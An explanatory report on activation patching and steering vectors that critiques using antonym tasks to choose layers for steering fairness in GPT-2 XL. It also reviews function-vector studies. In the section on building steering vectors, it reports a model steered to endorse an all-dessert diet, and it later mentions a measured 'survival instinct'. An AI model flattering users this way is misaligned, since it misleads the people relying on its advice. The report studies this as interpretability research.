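# Whether the parts of a language model found on a simple task are the right places to steer a different behaviour

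## What do localizing and steering a behaviour mean?

Activation steering changes a language model's output by altering its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it runs. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two more familiar ways of adapting a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, the fixed numbers that a model acquires in training, and prompting changes the input. Steering leaves both alone and changes only the values computed from them, so switching it off restores the original model.

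Researchers can make such a change at thousands of places in a model. Localization is one way to choose among them, by ranking how much each matters for some behaviour. This is easiest for a simple task with a single right answer, such as giving a word's antonym or naming the city where a landmark stands. The behaviours that people most want to change, such as fairness between social groups, rarely have a single right answer. Some researchers therefore localize on a simple proxy task, then steer a different target behaviour at the places they found. Niranjan, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *On the Limitations of Steering in Language Model Alignment*, did this with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. They measured which parts of the model mattered for antonyms and used the result to pick the layers where they steered towards values such as equality and impartiality. Whether this approach is sound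 depends on what localizing and steering each do to a model.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In Llama 2 7B Chat, which many steering experiments use, each vector holds 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

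Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, 32 per layer in Llama 2 7B, and each head moves information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The second is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a small network that works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it. For layer $l$, leaving out some rescaling steps:

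$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{heads}(x^{l}) + \text{MLP}\big(x^{l} + \text{heads}(x^{l})\big)$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is, at any depth, the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The heads within a layer work in parallel and their outputs also add up, so it makes sense to ask what a single head contributes.

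A vector added at layer 10 therefore stays in the sum for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. *MetaSteer* (2026) describes the residual stream as the most common place to steer, partly because it is accessible throughout the computation. It also notes that a change there can affect many later computations at once, which makes it hard to alter only one behaviour.

In this report, a site is any place in the model where one can intervene: the residual stream at some layer, the output of one head, or either of these at a particular token. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, has 28 layers with 16 heads each, so its heads alone provide 448 sites, and more if each token is counted separately. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task.

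### Activation patching on one antonym prompt

Suppose a prompt lists the pairs hot–cold, tall–short and fast–slow, and then gives the word "empty". The right answer is "full", but the prompt contains no instruction, so the model can only infer the task from the examples. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) used prompts of this kind with activation patching, a method that needs three runs of the model. The probabilities in this example are invented.

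In the clean run, the model processes the original prompt and gives "full" a probability of 0.60. The researcher saves the output of every attention head. For the corrupted run, the researcher shuffles the answers so that the pairs read hot–slow, tall–cold and fast–short, and leaves "empty" at the end. The examples no longer show a consistent relationship, and the probability of "full" drops to 0.10. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one head's output with that head's output from the clean run. Everything after that head runs as usual on the altered values, and the probability of "full" rises to 0.35.

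The indirect effect of the head is the change that this one patch produced:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}} = 0.35 - 0.10 = 0.25$$

Corruption lowered the probability by 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, so the patch recovered half of the gap. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports its patching results as this kind of percentage, where 0% means the patch recovered nothing and 100% means it fully restored the clean prediction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalize the same way but measure the gap in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

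To localize a behaviour, the researcher repeats the patched run for every head, which means 448 runs per prompt in GPT-J, averages each head's effect over many prompts, and ranks the heads. Todd and colleagues pasted in each head's average output over many clean prompts instead of its output on a single one. They also added up the average outputs of the top-ranked heads to get a function vector, a single vector that can make the model perform the task on a new prompt.

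Indirect effects need not sum to the whole gap, so an effect of 0.25 does not show that the head holds half of the antonym task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of two components that the task needs jointly. Restoring either one alone achieves nothing, because the other is still in its corrupted state. Copying activations from the corrupted run into the clean one would expose both, since breaking either breaks the answer. Copying from clean to corrupted identifies activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying from corrupted to clean identifies those that are necessary for it. The ranking can change with this choice and with others in the method.

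Causal tracing is an older form of the procedure. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name instead of using a second prompt, then restored the clean state at one layer and one token at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. They also found strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, and called these unsurprising. A patch carries everything the clean run has computed up to that point, so a patch near the output already contains most of the answer.

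### The contrast decides what a patch can find

Patching can only detect what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a prompt about the location of the Colosseum. Patching in activations from the same sentence about the Louvre identifies the sites that process the landmark and what the model recalls about it. If the activations come from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence instead, patching identifies the sites that track the prompt's language, but it can miss those that recall the city, because that recall may be the same in both runs.

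The two prompts in the antonym example contain the same words and end in "empty", but only one has examples that show a usable pattern. A head that scores highly may therefore carry the information that the task is "give the opposite", but the score does not imply that the head stores which words are opposites. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, notes that researchers define a circuit relative to one behaviour, one measure and one contrast between clean and corrupted inputs, so the results often depend on all three.

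### A site where information is readable need not be a site where it acts

Patching takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use a probe instead, or use one first to narrow down the sites to patch. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations at one site. If it succeeds, the information is present at that site in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it there. A vector that an early layer writes into the residual stream can stay readable for many layers after the last computation that depends on it.

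Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, measured both properties in Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. They had the model play both sides of research-planning conversations between people of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, who never mentioned their credentials. A probe for the partner's level was most accurate at layer 8, where it scored 0.79 (chance is 0.25). Injecting a difference in expertise at that layer barely changed the final layer (a normalized effect of 0.01). Injecting it at layer 36 had an effect of 0.86, although the probe's accuracy had fallen to near chance by layer 40.

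The effect score comes from a probe at the last layer, where little about expertise is readable, so a second check deserves more weight. Patches in late layers changed about one in three of the model's five most probable next tokens, while patches at layer 8 changed almost none. These results come from one model and 28 synthetic conversations, and the exact layers will surely differ elsewhere.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, also found this mismatch, in both directions, in image models that count objects. Some middle-layer sites influenced the count even though a probe could barely read it there, while some final-layer sites let a probe read the count accurately but did not influence the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated the features that a probe for deception used from those that drove the language model's own true-or-false answers.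 Disturbing the features that only the probe used changed the probe's output but not the model's behaviour. So when someone says they have found "where" a model represents fairness, it matters whether they used a probe or a patch.

### Building and adding a steering vector

*DISCO* (2025) identifies the difference of means as the most frequently used form of steering vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied it to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and to six other behaviours. They took multiple-choice questions with one sycophantic answer and one that was not. For each question they ran the model twice, once with the letter of the sycophantic answer at the end and once with the other letter, and recorded the activations $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ at that letter in a given layer. The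 steering vector is the average difference over all $N$ questions:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

The two prompts in a pair are identical except for the last letter, so shared features such as topic and wording should cancel when we subtract one set of activations from the other. This hopefully leaves the direction that separates sycophantic answers from the rest. For example, if activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and the sycophantic ones averaged (3, 1) and the others averaged (1, 2), the steering vector would be (2, −1).

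To steer, one adds the vector to the residual stream $h$ at the chosen layer, for every token after the user's prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering, and its sign determines whether the model moves towards the behaviour or away from it. In an example from Panickssery and colleagues, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. When they added the sycophancy vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B with $\alpha = 2$, the model called this a great idea. With $\alpha = -2$, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat.

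The typical length of residual stream vectors varies with depth and between models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the same $\alpha$ can therefore be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another. Anyone comparing two sites has to scale $\alpha$ to the typical vector length at each, or a difference in steering strength will look like an effect of location.

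Steering harder can also degrade the text, as Panickssery and colleagues saw at large multipliers. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tuned steering on four models so that each would lose at most one percentage point on any of three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. On fresh questions, only 37.5% of the resulting interventions both kept their effect on the behaviour and stayed within that limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did.

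### Site and direction are separate choices

The steering formula leaves open which vector to add and where to add it. Panickssery and colleagues chose where with a layer sweep, which selects a site purely by its results and involves no localization. They computed a vector at every layer and tried steering at each one. Steering worked best at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter model, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter one.

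Other methods choose the site and the direction in separate steps. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes one for truthfulness that trains a probe on every attention head, keeps the heads whose probes predict best, and then computes the direction in each of those heads as a difference of means. If a proxy task such as antonyms determines the layer for steering fairness, the direction can still come from examples of fair and unfair text.

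Where to steer and which direction to steer in are separate choices, but a direction is specific to its site. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) followed the effect of vectors trained to improve reasoning at single layers. The shift that an early vector caused in later layers was nearly at right angles to the vectors trained for those layers, so the early vector was not simply producing the same shift as the later ones. If steering at some layer does nothing, the layer may be wrong or the vector may be. A fair test of sites therefore builds a new vector at each site by the same method and keeps everything else the same.

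### Editing weights is a different intervention

Causal tracing became well known together with a method for rewriting facts. Meng and colleagues traced factual recall to MLPs in the middle layers, then changed the weights of one such MLP so that the model would, for instance, place the Space Needle in Paris. Such an edit acts on every later prompt until someone reverses it, whereas a steering vector acts only while someone is adding it. Zhang and colleagues judge that weight updates give stronger and more lasting control but need much more compute, and that activation interventions need little compute but are more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Weight edits and steering can start from the same localization, but a finding about where weight edits succeed is only indirect evidence about where steering will.

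### Three claims inside one inference

Choosing a site on antonyms and steering fairness there relies on three claims:

1. The site matters for the proxy task.
2. The same site matters for the target behaviour.
3. The site is a good place to intervene on the target behaviour.

Patching on antonym prompts is evidence about which parts of a model matter for that task, but it is not enough to show that the same parts matter for a different behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result applies only to the kind of prompts used to produce it. For example, a head that carries a pattern from worked examples to the end of the prompt would rank high on the antonym task, but it might have nothing to carry when the prompt is a question about whom to hire, with no worked examples.

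The second claim can be true without the third. A site may affect how a model treats different groups and also carry information about grammar, topic and the names of the people involved. Steering there strongly enough to change the treatment would then garble the other information.

Steering can also work at a site that normally plays no part in the behaviour. Later layers work from a running sum, so a vector added at such a site can still reach the components that produce the behaviour. Successful steering at a proxy-chosen site is therefore weak evidence that the proxy task is a good way to choose sites, since many other sites might have worked too. Testing this requires repeating the intervention at randomly picked sites (a random-site control), at sites found by localizing the target behaviour itself (target-chosen sites), and at the layer that works best in a layer sweep.

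## What happened when antonyms chose the layers for steering fairness?

Niranjan and colleagues wanted to reduce demographic bias in the text GPT-2 XL generates about people, and to see where steering fails to do this. They used an antonym task to choose which layers to steer, and they call the work a proof of concept.

### From antonym heads to three layers

Each prompt gave a few questions and answers about opposites and then asked for the opposite of a new word. In the corrupted versions, the answers were unrelated words. The researchers patched clean activations into the corrupted runs and recorded how much patching each attention head changed the log probability of the right antonym. While measuring one head, they ablated (switched off) all the others in its layer, which Todd and colleagues had left running. Ablating the others isolates the head's effect, but it can overrate a head whose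 effect they would normally duplicate, and it can miss heads that matter only in combination.

They chose layers 3, 8 and 18 based on these scores. They give no rule for getting from heads to layers, so it is unclear whether a layer was chosen for one strong head or several moderate ones.

The steering vectors came from pairs of opposing concepts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) had already steered GPT-2 XL this way in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, using pairs such as "Love" and "Hate". Niranjan and colleagues added a vector for equality (as opposed to inequality) at layer 8 with a coefficient of 3, one for impartiality (as opposed to prejudice) at layer 18 with a coefficient of 11, and one for non-partisanship (as opposed to partisanship) at layer 3 with a coefficient of 8. They found the coefficients by trial.

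### Three prompts, with and without steering

The test prompts feature five invented people who differ in ethnicity, gender and religion. The paper shows continuations with and without steering for three prompts, and the steering combines two vectors each time.

| Prompt | Vectors added | Unsteered continuation | Steered continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Christian recruiter chooses between Sean Morgan, a Christian man, and Maria Antonella Estupinan, an agnostic woman | Equality (layer 8), impartiality (layer 18) | The recruiter hires the Christian and mentions the church | The recruiter hires "her because she is the best candidate for the job" |
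| During the trial of Farooq Hassan, something about him becomes evident | Non-partisanship (layer 3), equality (layer 8) | He is a serious threat and has assaulted someone with a knife | He is not a party to the lawsuit and did not know of it |
| Students choose between Kwame Matthews, an atheist African American, and Lucy Fen Xiu, a Buddhist from East Asia | Non-partisanship (layer 3), impartiality (layer 18) | Fen Xiu wins | The first female president wins, and Matthews is then both "a black student" and the first Asian-American woman in the post |

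Niranjan and colleagues count the hiring case as a success because the reason for the decision shifts from religion to merit. They call the trial case an overcorrection that denies Hassan's involvement despite the evidence, but the prompt contains no evidence against him. The knife assault appears only in the unsteered continuation, where the model made it up. The steered text is still wrong, because Hassan is on trial in the prompt and must therefore be a party to the case.

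They take the election output as a sign that steering works poorly when a prompt contains a lot of social detail. The unsteered model had let Fen Xiu win, which shows no obvious bias, so steering only added a contradiction. They conclude that steering is promising for reducing bias but may not be a robust basis for aligning models in general. They recommend calibrating steering more finely and adapting it to the context.

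The complexity of the prompts might explain the failures. So might the vector at layer 3, which was used for both bad outputs but not the good one. Three examples are too few to separate these explanations, and because every output combines two vectors at two layers, none of them isolates the effect of a single site.

### A fair decision is hard to see in one continuation

The hiring output does not show that the model became fairer. A model is biased about religion if its decisions change when only the candidates' religions change, so the test needs a second version of the prompt in which the woman is Christian and the man agnostic. If the steered model hires her again, steering may only have made it favour women, or whichever candidate comes last in the prompt.

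*Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses this kind of control for résumé screening. Its synthetic résumés differ only in the applicant's full name, with 320 first names spread across eight combinations of race and gender. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that interview rates differed between groups by up to 12% once the prompts included realistic details such as company names. A gap of that size can't be detected from a single continuation. If about half of all applicants get an interview, measuring the gap with a standard error of one percentage point takes roughly 5,000 independent decisions per group.

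*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering worked on average for all seven types of prompt it tested, but that the effect varied widely between individual samples and was often the opposite of the one intended. One good and two bad outputs could therefore come from a vector that works moderately well or from one that hardly works at all.

### The case for antonyms, and what they leave out

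Niranjan and colleagues chose antonyms because they offer binary contrasts with little ambiguity or noise. This is a good reason, since patching can then use the probability of the correct antonym as its measure. Anyone who localizes on fairness directly has to construct a measure, and it may be a poor one.

Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, audited one such attempt on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The method asks a model to choose between social groups (who is more trustworthy, men or women?) and labels an answer unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines. It then ablates the attention heads that score highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones. Alam found that the wording of the prompt explained 64% of the variation in the head scores. When the model had to answer in one short sentence, the label "unfair" and the mention of a protected group coincided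 in 59 of 60 answers, so it was impossible to tell from the scores whether the heads responded to unfairness or to the mention of a group. Ablating the selected heads did not make either model fairer in any test that left the text usable. The same procedure did find heads whose removal made the models decline less often, so it could detect an effect. Using antonyms to choose the layers avoids the problem of separating unfairness from the mention of a group.

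The disadvantage of antonym prompts is that they measure something other than fairness. They are less relevant than they may seem from the fact that "equality" and "inequality" are opposites. An antonym prompt requires the model to give the opposite of any word, whereas the equality vector is a direction between two particular concepts, and none of the three test prompts requires an opposite. The paper's abstract refers to antonym-based function vectors, but a function vector for antonyms, as Todd and colleagues use the term, would make the model reply with opposites rather than make a recruiter impartial.

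Choosing layers by their heads' scores also loses information. A head's score reflects what that head writes into the residual stream, but the steering vectors were added to the whole stream, which also contains what earlier layers wrote. If a vector is added after its layer's heads have run, the high-scoring heads in that layer never process it. The paper does not specify whether the vectors were added before or after the heads ran.

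Niranjan and colleagues also steered each value at a different layer. They report that layers with more influence needed smaller coefficients, but equality, layer 8 and a coefficient of 3 always occurred together. That coefficient may have been enough because the equality vector was longer than the others, or because the concept was easier to steer. Depth also matters, because the typical length of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of GPT-2 XL. At layer 18 it is roughly one and a half times what it was at layer 8, so a vector of fixed length shifts it proportionally less. Testing all nine combinations of the three values and three layers would have separated the effect of the value from that of the layer.

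### Layer numbers in a model with 48 layers

Niranjan and colleagues describe GPT-2 XL as having 28 layers with 16 heads each, but a GPT-2 XL configuration file on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face lists 48 layers with 25 heads each. The figures 28 and 16 belong to GPT-J, one of the models Todd and colleagues used.

A slip in the description is the most likely explanation for the figures of 28 layers and 16 heads per layer, because the paper gives the right number of parameters for GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion. If so, the results stand. But if the analysis really covered only those layers and heads, it scored 448 of the model's 1,200 heads and skipped the last 20 layers. If the antonym analysis ran on GPT-J and the steering on GPT-2 XL, the choice of layers has no basis, because layer 18 is 64% of the way through GPT-J and 38% of the way through GPT-2 XL.

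The paper also says that its choice of model follows Panickssery and colleagues, but they used Llama 2 Chat. Turner and colleagues did use GPT-2 XL, and their results weaken the case for the antonym step. They injected a vector for the topic of weddings at different layers and counted wedding-related words. The vector already worked at the first layer, worked best at layer 6, where it succeeded more than 90% of the time against a baseline of about 2%, and then became less effective with depth. Layers 3 and 8 are close to that peak. Weddings are a topic and not a social value, so the best layer for equality could be elsewhere, but these results gave reason to expect some effect at layers 3 and 8 whatever the antonym scores were. Using antonyms to choose the layers was new. Turner and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues both chose theirs by steering the behaviour they cared about and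 looking at the results.

### A comparison that would test the choice

A test of whether antonyms are a good guide would steer a single value, such as equality, at layers chosen in four ways: by antonyms, by the hiring task itself, at random, and by trying every layer and keeping the best. It would then compare how much each choice reduces the gap in hiring decisions between groups. The layers chosen by antonyms would be those that rank highest on that task, such as 3, 8 and 18. To rank layers on the hiring task, one would change only the applicant's name in a prompt, copy each layer's activations from one version of the prompt into the other, and measure how far the decision changes.

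Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, give an example of choosing sites by their effect on the target behaviour, though their transformer makes predictions from tables of data rather than text. They changed a sensitive attribute in a person's record, looked for the layers through which the change affected the prediction, and then steered to reduce the attribute's influence. This method is easy to confuse with a layer sweep. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) also selects layers by their "indirect effect" on the target behaviour, but it measures that effect by adding a steering vector at each layer, which would count as a sweep in this comparison.

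Every site needs its own vector for equality and an equally thorough search for the right strength. Raj tested nine strengths, from −2 to 2, at each of nine candidate layers and took the best result in each direction. The same search would have to cover every site here, with strengths scaled to the length of the residual stream vectors. Because a sweep also selects the best of 48 layers, part of that layer's lead will be luck, so the final scores must come from prompts not used in the sweep.

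The text also has to stay readable. In one of Alam's tests, ablating the selected heads seemed to lower the rate of unfair answers by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the output had become unclassifiable. The comparison should report such output separately and never count it as fair. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) discards any steering strength that makes the text too disfluent, and for one behaviour in a Llama model this left eight layers with no usable strength. Those layers should count as failures, because leaving them out would make whichever method chose them look better than it was.

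A comparison with random sites needs more than one draw. Alam replaced the selected heads with random ones from the same layers and repeated this ten times. On one model, the nine draws that left the text usable produced unfairness rates between 64% and 100%, compared with 76% for the unaltered model. A single draw could therefore have suggested either that random heads reduce unfairness or that they increase it. For single layers in GPT-2 XL, the sweep covers all 48, so its average is the random baseline. The published outputs used pairs of layers, and there are 1,128 possible pairs, so a baseline for them would require sampling.

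| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Proxy-chosen sites match the best layer in the sweep, and random sites do much worse | Antonyms are a useful guide to where to steer fairness and save the cost of a sweep |
| All four kinds of site work about equally well | The site hardly matters, and localizing on antonyms is harmless but unnecessary |
| Target-chosen sites match the sweep, but proxy-chosen sites do no better than random ones | Localization works, but antonyms are the wrong task for it |
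| The sweep finds good layers, but neither proxy-chosen nor target-chosen sites beat random ones | Localization does not predict where steering works, so a better proxy task would not help |
| Proxy-chosen sites beat target-chosen ones | Antonyms pick out layers with broad influence, or the fairness measure is too noisy to localize on |
| Proxy-chosen sites do worse than random ones | Antonyms lead to places where steering does damage, perhaps because many other tasks depend on them |
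| No site works | The experiment says nothing about how to choose sites |

The result in the top row would need repeating with other values and other models, because it could easily be a coincidence. If 12 of the 48 layers were good places to steer, three layers picked at random would include at least one of them 59% of the time.

The outcome in the bottom row is plausible. *Sweep Less, Steer More* found that steering at any layer barely changed one model's survival instinct, as measured by its answers to questions about it, and *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* describes many behaviours that resisted steering at every layer and strength. If equality does too, the next step would be to change the vector, for example by building it from many pairs of fair and unfair decisions instead of a pair of words.

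## What do function vectors locate, and how general is it?

Todd and colleagues studied more than 40 short tasks and found that the same few attention heads mattered for many of them. Their experiments suggest that when a prompt consists of worked examples, these heads carry information about which task the examples show. Much of the hope that a simple task can reveal generally useful sites in a model comes from this work. Finding the heads with an antonym task would be an easy first step towards steering almost anything if they shaped the model's behaviour in general, but the experiments don't show that they do.

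### From worked examples to a vector

Todd and colleagues started with a simpler experiment. They averaged GPT-J's residual stream at the last token of many antonym prompts, then added this average at layer 12 while the model processed a single word with no examples. The model gave the word's antonym 24.3% of the time. The average evidently contained information about the task, and they used activation patching to find the attention heads that had supplied it.

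They worked with few-shot prompts, which give several worked examples of a task (here ten) and then a new input. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, they averaged the head's output $a_{\ell j}$ at the last token over a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts for task $t$:

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

They then made 25 corrupted prompts per task by shuffling the answers in the examples, and measured the head's indirect effect on each one by pasting in $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$. If $\text{IE}_t(a_{\ell j})$ is the mean of these effects for task $t$, the head's average indirect effect is the mean over the set $T$ of all tasks:

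$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\text{IE}_t(a_{\ell j})$$

For GPT-J, $T$ contained 18 tasks that the model could do from ten examples. Even the strongest head had an average indirect effect of only about 0.053, which means that patching it raised the probability of the right answer by about five percentage points. Todd and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring heads as a set $A$ and summed their average outputs on one task to get that task's function vector:

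$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in A}\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The ten heads are the same for every task, but their average outputs differ between tasks, so each task has its own vector. In GPT-J, accuracy on most tasks levelled off at roughly ten heads. The vectors for larger models used more heads, up to 100 for Llama 2 70B.

To make the model perform the task on a new prompt, Todd and colleagues added $v_t$ to the residual stream at the prompt's last token. They usually added it about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 in GPT-J, because that worked well in practice. Six of the ten heads they used to build the vector are in layers 11 to 24, after the layer where they added it. They therefore used localization to choose what went into the vector, but not where to add it. This makes function vectors weaker evidence than they may seem for steering at the places where localization finds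 important heads.

### How well the vectors work

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on prompts with shuffled examples and on zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples. These are the average accuracies over six tasks: antonyms, capital cities, capitalization, English–French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples with vector | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with vector |
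|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test used only inputs that the model answers correctly when given ten examples, so the 57.5% for GPT-J is the share of an existing ability that the vector restores. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence beginning 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the share of antonyms from 1.5% to 55.2%.

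The choice of heads matters. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), Adler, Byers and Crovella repeated the test on GPT-J with three tasks. Vectors from Todd and colleagues' ten heads gave zero-shot accuracies between 76% and 100%, while vectors from ten random heads gave at most 1%.

A function vector seems to start a computation in later layers instead of adding the answer directly. A short piece of algebra shows why this must be so for antonyms. Suppose that adding a fixed vector $v$ turned the representation of "big" into that of "small". The same $v$ would also have to turn "small" into "big", so that

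$$\text{big} + v = \text{small}, \qquad \text{small} + v = \text{big} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 2v = 0$$

The antonym vector works on both words of a pair, which simple addition can't explain. Adding the vector twice would have to return the original word, so the vector would have to be zero and would change nothing. Later layers must therefore combine it with the input word to compute the answer. Function vectors also lose almost all their effect when added in the last layers, where little computation remains.

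### The same heads matter for many short tasks

Averaging over 18 tasks favours heads that help with many of them. A head that raised the probability of the right answer by 0.30 on antonyms and had no effect on the other 17 tasks would score 0.30 / 18 ≈ 0.017, far below the top head's 0.053. The method could therefore miss the heads most specific to antonyms, and the heads it selects could look general because their scores were averaged across tasks.

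This does not explain most of the result. Todd and colleagues also plotted the effects for each task separately, and the heads with larger effects were fairly consistent across tasks. Adler and colleagues measured this consistency by running the patching procedure on one task at a time. They recovered seven of the ten published heads from antonyms alone, eight from capital cities and seven from past tenses. For antonyms, the top five matched exactly.

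This is good evidence that the antonym task can represent other short tasks in GPT-J, and it suggests that the heads have little to do with opposites. They mainly use the answers in the worked examples, as one would expect of heads that detect what the examples have in common. Three of the ten also behave as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

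The conclusion is limited by the choice of tasks. Nearly all of them map a word or short text to a short correct answer, and none measures an attitude or value of the model. The closest is labelling film reviews as positive or negative, which tests whether a model recognises somebody else's attitude. That was one of four tasks where the function vector had little effect in GPT-J, along with giving synonyms, naming an athlete's sport and putting a word's first letter in lower case.

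Shuffling the answers in an antonym prompt doesn't change how the model treats social groups, so any head responsible for that treatment would behave much the same with or without the shuffling and score near zero. The experiments of Todd and colleagues therefore provide almost no evidence about where fairness is located in the model, including whether it is in the antonym heads.

### A change of format keeps the heads but changes the vector

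If the heads represent "opposite" as an abstract concept, their output should be similar whether the examples are in English, in French or in multiple-choice form. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, tested this in Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They ranked heads by patching on English antonyms alone, then on English, French and multiple-choice antonyms together. The two lists of 100 heads overlapped by 89%. Some overlap is expected because the combined set includes the English prompts, but the ranking did not depend much on the format.

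*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) extended the same group's earlier test to seven concepts, including antonyms, synonyms, translation and plurals, and to four models from the Llama and Qwen families. The prompt format influenced the function vectors more than the concept did. Vectors for the same concept were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice ones. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from prompts of the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

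Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that represent the concept regardless of format. For each head, they recorded its output on 1,050 prompts and computed the similarity of every pair of outputs. A head scored highly if its outputs were more similar for prompts that shared a concept than for prompts that did not. They summed the outputs of the top-scoring heads to get a concept vector.

These heads are almost entirely different from the ones that patching finds. In every model, the two top-five lists had no heads in common, and the top-20 lists shared between zero and four. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the top-100 lists shared 28 heads, whereas two random lists of 100 from its 1,024 heads would share about ten. In the 2025 study, too, many of the heads that best represented the concept scored low on patching. Opiełka and colleagues still found the function-vector heads and not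 the concept heads when they copied activations from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice ones, so the result was not a side effect of patching within one format.

They then tested which vectors could steer the model. Each prompt mixed two tasks, such as antonyms and English–French translation, and ended with a new word. When that word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured translation, giving the first part of the French word a probability of 49% and the antonym "sweet" only 2%. The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most, in percentage points, when they added an antonym vector.

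| Prompts used to build the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31 and "dou" +27, which begin French antonyms | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | An opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vector encoded the format as well as the concept, so it had the strongest effect when the formats matched but steered the model towards the wrong kind of answer when they differed. Concept vectors were more consistent but generally weaker, and they had little effect on prompts without examples. In the 2025 study, they worked best at ten times their natural strength.

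The output of a head with a low patching score can still be useful for steering, since the concept heads scored low but supplied working vectors. The two methods pick different heads from similar layers, so someone who uses the scores only to choose a layer might choose the same one with either method.

### Steering can work where the answer is not readable

Changing only the wording of a prompt is a milder test than changing its format. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested wording changes on 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using eight wordings per task. For antonyms, these included "The opposite of X is" and a formula-like "antonym(X) =". Nadaf also used simpler vectors than Todd and colleagues did, subtracting the average residual stream on zero-shot prompts from the average on prompts with examples, without selecting any heads.

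These vectors transferred well. In the Llama 3.1 8B base model, antonym vectors reached 73.8% accuracy on the wording they came from and 74.4% on other wordings. Accuracy fell most for English–Spanish translation, from 83.3% to 65.6%. The contrast with the multiple-choice results makes sense, since all of Nadaf's wordings require the same kind of answer, while a multiple-choice question requires a letter. Each wording also names the task, so the vector only has to strengthen a request already in the prompt.

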